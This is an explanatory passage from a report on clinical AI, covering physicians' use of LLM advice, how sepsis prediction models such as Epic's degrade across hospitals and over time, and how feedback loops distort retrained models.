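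### Incomplete advice and unused advice

Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A doctor who followed only a model's advice would have put the patient at risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for a doctor who did nothing.

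More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions. These may be especially hard to catch, because a plan that lacks an important test can look as complete as one that includes it. A doctor who relies on such a plan makes the same kind of error as the students who missed a dangerous drug because no alert appeared.

The 2026 version of the paper adds a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The researchers scored the plans with a version of the F-measure that gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than they did without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left good suggestions from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. When they used AI, they averaged fewer than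 two exchanges with it per case.

If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did in those conversations. The physicians' plans and the model's suggestions therefore each included good items that the other lacked. This does not show that accepting every suggestion is safe, because the study included no deliberately wrong advice and used one of the strongest models available. It gives good evidence that physicians underuse good advice, but little evidence about how well they resist bad advice.

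Clinicians also often fail to follow correct advice. Bentegeac and colleagues' participants corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had offered the right diagnosis, and GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, well above the assisted group. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians with access to GPT-4 to physicians with only conventional resources. Bentegeac and colleagues report that access raised scores by only two points, which chance could explain, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. If a hospital only told its doctors to trust AI less, they might therefore follow less wrong advice but also miss more of the correct advice that they already too often fail to use.

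### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations would protect patients if they helped clinicians spot wrong advice. The heat maps did not do this, and the evidence on written explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, while the other two formats had no clear effect.

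But GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness, but they found no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The reasoning also did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, they gave the same answer about 30% of the time, with or without the reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning also did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

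Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported the wrong answer. Support was generally a useful sign, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where physicians found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others. But there were few wrong answers, and the study did not assign support at random, so some physicians may have judged a source more favourably because the answer had already persuaded them.

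A system could also display how uncertain it is. This would direct attention to the right cases only if the system were less confident when wrong, and Wu and colleagues write that language models cannot reliably signal their uncertainty. Spitzer and colleagues' ranked lists showed uncertainty by offering alternative diagnoses, but with little success. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw a single wrong diagnosis without the list. The two formats were wrong on different cases, so the list may not account for the whole difference.

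Clinicians should be less likely to adopt an AI's answer without thinking if they have to give their own view first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after forming their own. Physicians who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial did not test whether answering first protects physicians from wrong advice.

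The trial revealed a drawback of answering first. The physicians pasted their answers into the chat, and GPT-4's analysis then moved towards them, although its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Software could avoid this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has finished its own analysis. Participants may also put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, the AI group's first answers were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, though the trial did not test whether reduced effort was the cause.

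Training probably helps clinicians use a good model, but a bad one can still mislead them. The doctors misled by planted errors in Pakistan had all taken the 20-hour course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers another trial, in which all 60 physicians had received AI training. Bentegeac and colleagues report that those with access to a model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Neither trial compared trained doctors with untrained ones, so we don't know how much the training contributed.

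Doctors may not discover a system's mistakes through practice. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or hardly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the physicians struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

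### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made with a system's help, whereas loss of skill would make clinicians worse when they work without it. Abdelqader and colleagues worry that junior clinicians in particular may slowly lose the ability to reason through cases if they leave that work to AI. The language-model trials cannot show whether this happens, because each participant used the tool for at most about 20 cases.

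The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the change and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

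This was an observational study with no comparison group of centres that had not adopted AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Critics pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The detection rate in the 734 examinations with AI was also below the earlier rate, at 25.3%. Lost skill could account for that only if it outweighed the help from the AI, whereas a heavier workload or a change in patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors used to having it point things out may have become less vigilant without losing any ability to recognise an adenoma.

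A stronger test would randomise doctors, instead of examination dates, to work with or without AI for several months. Researchers could then switch the AI off for everyone, compare the two groups' detection rates, and keep measuring them long enough to see whether any difference disappeared.

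## Why can a model fail in another hospital?

A model that is usually right in one hospital may be wrong much more often in the next. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. If *x* is what the record contains about a patient and *y* is the outcome, the training data follow one hospital's joint distribution of the two:

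$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Any of these terms can be different elsewhere.

### Patients, frequencies and meanings

*P(x)* differs between hospitals that treat different kinds of patients. Training data from a community hospital may include few people on chemotherapy, which lowers white blood cell counts. A model trained on that data would have to score many such patients in a cancer centre.

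*P(y)*, the frequency of the outcome, can differ between hospitals. Suppose an early-warning system has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. In a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, it would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about 47% of alerts would be correct. In a hospital where 2% develop it, there would be 16 true alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, and only about 14% would be correct. The AUC could be identical in the two hospitals, because it does not depend on how common sepsis is.

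*P(y | x)* changes when the same entry in the record means something different. In the Boston records described earlier, a blood test at 4 a.m. was a sign that doctors were worried. Some hospitals might draw everyone's blood at 4 a.m. to have the results ready for the morning round, and a model trained in Boston could overestimate the risk for a whole ward there. This change is the hardest to notice because a hospital can compare its patients' ages and test results with the training data straight away, but it needs to know the outcomes to discover that the entries mean something different.

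### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals went on to use it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

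Epic took its labels from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who helped to test the model, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had trained it to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment.

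In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on more than 38,000 admissions to their hospital. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives the results at a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would have had to assess 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

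Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore doesn't measure distribution shift alone. Some of it would probably have appeared under the Michigan definition even in the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

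A later study of nine hospitals gives clearer evidence of shift because it compared them with one another. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, several illnesses at once, or cancer. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, cite outside tests of this first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

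An early warning of sepsis is most useful before anyone suspects it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Kamran and colleagues developed to test whether a model can predict sepsis that early. The method counts only predictions made before a clinician ordered antibiotics, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which rises in severe sepsis. The first Epic model became less accurate when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and Wong and colleagues write that it did not maintain even a moderate level of performance. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis must have come from data that reflected the doctors' own actions.

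### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. It also let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

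Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned the new version locally. For each system, they found the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
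| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. On the same visits, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new version also performed much better before clinicians suspected sepsis, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

But the four systems would need very different thresholds. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct than in Michigan, because its false positive rate was much lower. Wong and colleagues suggest the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. In Michigan, 39% of cases began in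 the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory.

The table also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases there, not 60%. Clinicians could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis.

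A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 for one used in public health surveillance. For Sepsis-3, it fell to 0.75 when the team kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, but it did not fall when they used the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cut-off.

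### From Boston to Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports a test across a greater distance. The researchers trained neural networks on intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to predict, every hour, whether a patient would develop sepsis within the next six hours. They applied the networks without retraining to BerlinICU, a dataset of 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2012 and 2021.

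The networks had an AUC of 0.84 on Boston patients outside the training data and 0.67 on patients in Berlin. At a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity, a patient without sepsis set off about 6 alarms a day in Boston and 13 in Berlin. Silencing the system for four hours after each alarm reduced these figures to about 1.4 and 3.4.

Sepsis was nearly twice as common in the Berlin data (10.3% of stays against 5.6%), but frequency alone does not change the AUC. The patients also differed in other ways; for example, 43% of those in Berlin received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 13% in Boston. The label differed too, because the Berlin data contained no laboratory cultures and the researchers instead treated at least three days of antibiotics as the sign of a suspected infection. The networks also used missing measurements as clues, and which measurements are missing depends on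 local testing habits. The study did not separate these causes.

Moving a model to another country may not be the main difficulty. In earlier work the paper cites, the AUC of similar models fell by 0.07 and 0.09 on two other European datasets and by 0.10 on data from other American hospitals.

The size of the loss in Berlin also depends on how it is measured. The figures of 0.84 and 0.67 come from continuous evaluation, which counts every hourly prediction. Fixed-horizon evaluation counts one prediction per patient, six hours before the onset of sepsis, and gave an AUC of 0.61 in Berlin. This second method cannot reproduce conditions on a ward, where nobody knows the time of onset in advance.

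Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset, so researchers must also decide which of their hours to count. Counting the whole stay includes the hours before discharge, when most patients are clearly recovering and the model can easily score them as low-risk. Researchers can instead cut each of these stays short at a time when some patient with sepsis fell ill. This lowered the Boston AUC by 0.06 and barely changed the Berlin one, so the drop in AUC between the two cities shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. The researchers prefer to count the whole stay, because a real system would monitor patients until they leave.

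Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest score. It is sensitive to length of stay, because a longer stay gives more chances for a high score by luck. If a healthy patient has a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* hours is

$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

or 21% after one day and 52% after three. In Berlin this counted against the model, and cutting the stays of patients without sepsis raised the peak-score AUC by 0.08.

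At Tufts Medicine, a hospital group near Boston, the same effect probably made the Epic model look better than it was. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version there without local tuning. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis, which left little time for false alarms, and 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.86 when the team used each patient's highest score, counting only the last eight hours before onset for those with sepsis. When they judged predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. The lower AUC may somewhat understate the model's performance. The team calculated it separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which excluded any accuracy the model gained from the fact that sepsis usually appears early in a stay.

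### From Taiwan to Boston

A medication-safety model lost much less when it moved. Chin, Song and colleagues, in *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, used a table of associations between drugs and diagnoses, built in much the same way as MedGuard's from 1.34 billion Taiwanese prescriptions. They applied it to outpatient prescriptions from two Boston hospitals. They also built a local version from 607,572 Boston prescriptions, and a hybrid that took each association from whichever source had seen the pair more often. Two physicians judged whether the diagnoses or other drugs on each test prescription justified every drug. These are the results at the standard threshold:

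| | Taiwanese | Local | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | 81% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 25% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 77% | 85% |

Training on local data alone brought no improvement, perhaps because the Taiwanese data were about 2,000 times larger. The hybrid was more accurate overall because it flagged fewer prescriptions. Among the 596 prescriptions in the test, it would have raised about 33 false flags, compared with 95 for the Taiwanese model, but missed about 56 unjustified prescriptions, compared with 28. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed prescription does.

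The sampling favoured the Taiwanese model, because the researchers chose half of the prescriptions from those it had flagged, to get enough unjustified ones. Unjustified prescriptions that it missed were therefore underrepresented, and its true sensitivity is probably below 88%. A prescription counted as unjustified may also only be missing a diagnosis, as MedGuard's later use in Taichung showed.

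The model may have worked well at the other hospital because doctors in both places treat most diseases with similar drugs. A sepsis model relies more on when staff take measurements and order tests, which varies between hospitals.

### Change within one hospital

A hospital can also change over time. Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied this in *AI Gone Astray*, using records from Beth Israel Deaconess. They had no access to Epic's model, so they trained their own models with similar inputs on patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on later patients. The table gives the AUCs of their neural networks.

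| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Epic's | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| The same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Vital signs and age only | 0.723 | 0.707 |

Most of the collapse in the top row came from the hospital's switch in October 2015 to ICD-10, a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. The network had learned only the old codes. When the researchers mixed all the years together for training and testing, including the codes barely improved the AUC, from 0.783 to 0.787. Mixing the years this way is common practice, and it would have hidden the problem completely.

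Staff also took fewer samples for laboratory culture early in a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. The definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff take cultures, so the label changed along with the inputs.

New record systems can cause similar problems by adding, dropping or renaming fields. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes two German hospitals where medication data became available only in 2016 and 2018. A model trained on earlier years could not have learned to use that data.

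COVID-19 brought a much more sudden change. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021) reports that Epic sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. The 2024 paper on the two German hospitals cites a case in which the alert rate more than doubled and the hospital shut the system down. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. But fever and fast breathing were no longer as clear a sign of bacterial infection.

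A model's performance does not always decay over time. At the two German hospitals, the researchers trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records and tested them on patients up to 2021. No model's AUC changed significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic. Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium, but there was no significant loss of usefulness in an analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones.

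Alerts can become a growing burden on staff even when a model's AUC is stable. At one of the two hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every case, the share of alerted patients who had sepsis would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record.

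Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the company that developed the models. They scored patients at discharge, when the record was complete, because the diagnosis codes gave no time of onset. The study is therefore better evidence that the models could still rank patients by risk than that they could still give early warnings.

### Validation, recalibration and retraining

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients, ideally without showing clinicians its output, as Dutta and colleagues did. This doesn't change the model, but it lets the hospital choose a suitable threshold or reject the model. The main obstacle is having too few cases. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients provide only 30 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% could mean a true value anywhere from about 42% to 78%. With 10,000 patients, the range narrows to about 54% to 66%.

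Published tests can't replace this work. TechTarget describes a review that found 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites, a small fraction of the hospitals that use them. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) found only three studies that reported a sepsis model's accuracy after it went live. Accuracy improved in one study and fell markedly in the other two. In one of those two, the false positive rate rose from 4% to 20%.

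If only the frequency of the outcome differs, from π in the old hospital to π′ in the new one, recalibration can correct a predicted risk *p* exactly:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the model predicts a risk of 30% for a patient, and sepsis affects 10% of patients in the old hospital and 2% in the new one, the corrected risk *p′* is about 7%. Recalibration needs far less data than retraining, and the researchers who tested models at the two German hospitals suggest it when predicted risks drift but the model still ranks patients well. It doesn't change the ranking, so it could not have raised the Boston networks' AUC of 0.67 in Berlin.

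Local retraining can improve the ranking because the model learns what entries mean in the new hospital. It also needs the most data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits, more than a small hospital could collect in years. It is unclear how much retraining adds, because Wong and colleagues tested only tuned copies of Epic's second version and Tuttle and colleagues tested only an untuned one. The untuned model's AUC at Tufts was 0.86, measured per patient, which is within the tuned models' range of 0.82 to 0.92, but the hospitals and methods differed. A hospital could measure the difference for itself by running both copies silently on the same patients.

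## How can a model change the data it learns from?

A model can change the data it learns from because clinicians act on its predictions and the hospital records what happens next. This differs from a pandemic or a new edition of the diagnosis codes, which changes the data whether or not the hospital uses a model. In a self-fulfilling loop, a false prediction causes the predicted outcome, or at least causes it to be recorded. In a self-defeating loop, a true prediction prompts care that prevents the outcome, so the prediction looks false in the records. If the hospital trains its next model on those records, a self-fulfilling loop makes that model overestimate the risk, and a self-defeating loop makes it underestimate the risk.

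### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Doctors could make self-fulfilling predictions long before they had AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so the family and the physician decide to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

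A model's mistake can carry over into its retrained version. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that helps doctors decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors offer it only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would have no data to show that these patients could now benefit. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* adds that the more widely doctors use such predictions, the more outcomes the predictions can influence.

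A false prediction can also create a label without changing the outcome. The Sepsis-3 definition counts cultures and antibiotics as signs of a suspected infection. If a false sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may count as a sepsis case in the next model's training data.

To illustrate the self-defeating loop, Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop. The model appears to have overestimated the risk, and it looks less accurate the better the treatment works. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study of how models in use affect their own later performance and that of other models. For example, a sepsis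 alert that saves lives changes the records used to train a model that predicts the risk of death.

The general theory of both loops is called performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone because any authoritative forecast would change the economy.

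In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, gave a partial answer. Suppose that publishing a forecast *ŷ* leads to the outcome *R(ŷ)*, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If *R* is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, so there is at least one forecast for which

$$y^*=R(y^*)$$

A forecast can come true even after everyone has reacted to it. But a hospital wouldn't necessarily find such a forecast by retraining its model, and patients wouldn't necessarily do well under it.

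### How false alarms become labels

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. About 10% of the patients had died. The team trained models to predict death from measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results.

In the scenario behind the simulation, a doctor who trusts a prediction of death gives the patient palliative care, which relieves symptoms, instead of treatment that could save the patient's life. If the prediction was wrong, a patient who would have survived with treatment dies, and the label in the data matches the prediction. Only false positives, which here are wrong predictions of death, can change the label this way. If the model wrongly predicts that a dying patient will survive, the patient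 gets full treatment and dies anyway, so the label is still correct.

In each round of the simulation, the current model scores a new batch of patients. If it flags a patient who in fact survived, the simulation randomly decides whether the clinician trusts the model, with a probability called the trust level. If the clinician trusts it, the simulation changes the patient's label from "survived" to "died". The simulation then updates the model with the new labels, resets the threshold to give the intended false positive rate on the recorded data, and tests the model on separate patients whose labels never change.

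Suppose a batch contains 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die even with full treatment. At a false positive rate of 20%, the model flags 180 of the other 900. With full trust in the model, all 180 are also recorded as deaths, raising the total from 100 to 280. With 50% trust, 90 of them are, and the total is 190.

Adam and colleagues updated a logistic regression this way 50 times, starting from a false positive rate of 20%. The false positive rate kept rising, but the AUC stayed stable because it measures only how the model ranks patients. That ranking stayed much the same while the model's threshold kept moving down it.

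The example shows why the threshold falls. With full trust, the records contain 720 survivors, and the model flagged none of them. Its false positive rate therefore appears to be zero, and the hospital can lower the threshold until the model flags 20% of the 720, or 144 more patients. The model now flags 324 of the 900 patients whom treatment could save, a true rate of 36%. If the ranking never changes and the hospital resets the threshold with only the latest batch, the true false positive rate *f* follows

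$$f_{n+1}=0.2+0.8\,t\,f_n$$

where *t* is the trust level. With full trust, the rate goes from 20% to 36%, 49% and 59%, and eventually approaches 100%. With 50% trust, it goes from 20% to 28% and 31%, and settles at 33%. This simplified version probably exaggerates the speed, because the simulation also used the original, correct labels to reset the threshold. But it helps to explain why Adam and colleagues found that scepticism among clinicians weakened the loop so much.

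The AUC may not stay stable either. The team also tested random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, on patients in rough order of admission from 1998 to 2019. When the labels were correct, a forest updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years, but with the feedback loop its AUC was lower than the other forest's.

The false positive rate rose fastest when the model was updated using only the latest batch of data, and most slowly when the update also used all the earlier data, including the original training set. Refitting the model each year on only the previous year's records was among the worst methods. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended this method because it adapts quickly when a new record system changes the data. Updating a model this way to handle distribution shift could therefore make a feedback loop worse.

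In another version, the simulated clinicians trusted the model less as its false positive rate on the original training data rose. This slowed the rise for one type of model but not for random forests. The forests' threshold went up with each update, so they raised fewer false alarms on the old data and the clinicians trusted them more. Real clinicians would have even less information, since they see only the contaminated outcomes, and a model appears to be always right if every patient it flags dies.

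Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. The computer changed labels directly and recorded a death for every false alarm that a clinician trusted. In practice, a doctor would rarely abandon treatment because of a score alone, and many patients would survive a wrong decision. Most early-warning systems also prompt clinicians to give more care, not less.

In a second set of simulations, Adam, Chang and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions (*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, 2022). Large neural networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because they can fit wrong labels more closely. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. Models also deteriorated less when only some false alarms became labels. Colacci, Adam and colleagues estimated that contaminated labels reduced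 the AUC of CHARTwatch, an early-warning system in Toronto, by less than 2% per retraining, though the losses add up (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025).

Silent testing before deployment cannot reveal the problem, as the 2022 paper points out. Clinicians don't see the predictions during silent testing, so the predictions cannot change any labels.

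### How successful warnings mislead the next model

Adam and colleagues deliberately left out correct predictions that prevent the outcome, which they regard as a different phenomenon. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley and colleagues analysed what happens when a hospital repeatedly retrains a model whose correct predictions prevent the outcome.

Consider patients who look identical in the records, and let *r<sub>n</sub>* be the risk that the *n*th model gives them. Clinicians see this score and adjust their care. Let *h(r)* be the share of these patients who still suffer the outcome when the score is *r*. The hospital then trains the next model on what happened. If that model estimates the risk accurately, its score is

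$$r_{n+1}=h(r_n)$$

A higher score prompts more care, which leads to fewer bad outcomes, so *h* is a decreasing function. Scores therefore alternate between high and low from one model to the next. The recursion assumes that the patient population and clinicians' responses to scores stay the same, that each model completely replaces the one before, and that the hospital trains it only on records from when its predecessor was in use.

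A toy rule, which is only an illustration, shows what can follow:

$$h(r)=0.4\,(1-kr)$$

Here 0.4 is the risk without any warning, and *kr* is the share of that risk that the extra care removes. A larger *k* means clinicians respond more strongly or the treatment works better. The first model learns from records made before there were any warnings, so its score is 0.40.

| Model | Score if *k* = 1.5 | Score if *k* = 2.5 |
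|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.16 | 0 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.22 | 0 |
| Later models | settle at 0.25 | keep alternating |

In the right-hand column, the first model's warnings lead to extra care that prevents every bad outcome. The second model, trained on those results, predicts no danger for these patients, so the extra care stops and 40% of them suffer the outcome. The third model is trained on the new results, and the warnings resume.

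The theorem in Liley and colleagues' paper gives the condition for this kind of oscillation. It depends on how steeply *h* falls at the score that reproduces itself, meaning the score that leads to outcomes at exactly the same rate. If a small increase in one model's score lowers the next model's score by less than that increase, the swings shrink and nearby scores settle. If it lowers the next score by as much or more, the scores can go on oscillating. The slope in the toy rule is −0.6 when *k* is 1.5 and −1 when *k* is 2.5, so retraining becomes less stable as the warnings become more effective.

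Retraining can settle on a model that is worse for patients. With *k* = 1.5, 16 of every 100 patients suffer the outcome under the first model, compared with 25 under the model that retraining eventually produces. The first model looks badly calibrated because it predicts 40 bad outcomes and only 16 occur, while the final model looks perfectly calibrated because it predicts 25 and 25 occur. A hospital that judged the two models by calibration would choose the final one, even though more patients suffer the outcome under it.

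This result depends on clinicians responding to a score of 0.25 the same way whichever model produced it. If they understood the score to mean a 25% risk despite treatment, they might keep treating these patients as intensively as before. The toy rule also leaves out the costs and side effects of the extra care.

### Stable models and good models

Perdomo and colleagues' theory covers both loops. Let θ be a model's parameters and *D*(θ) the distribution of the data that the hospital records while it uses that model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better:

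$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}\big(\theta,\,D(\theta_S)\big)$$

A model is a stable point if retraining it on the data it produces does not change it. The 0.25 in the toy rule is a stable point, and so is the ECMO model whose prediction of no survivors comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model. A different model might still have a lower risk (average prediction error) on the data it would itself produce.

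Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

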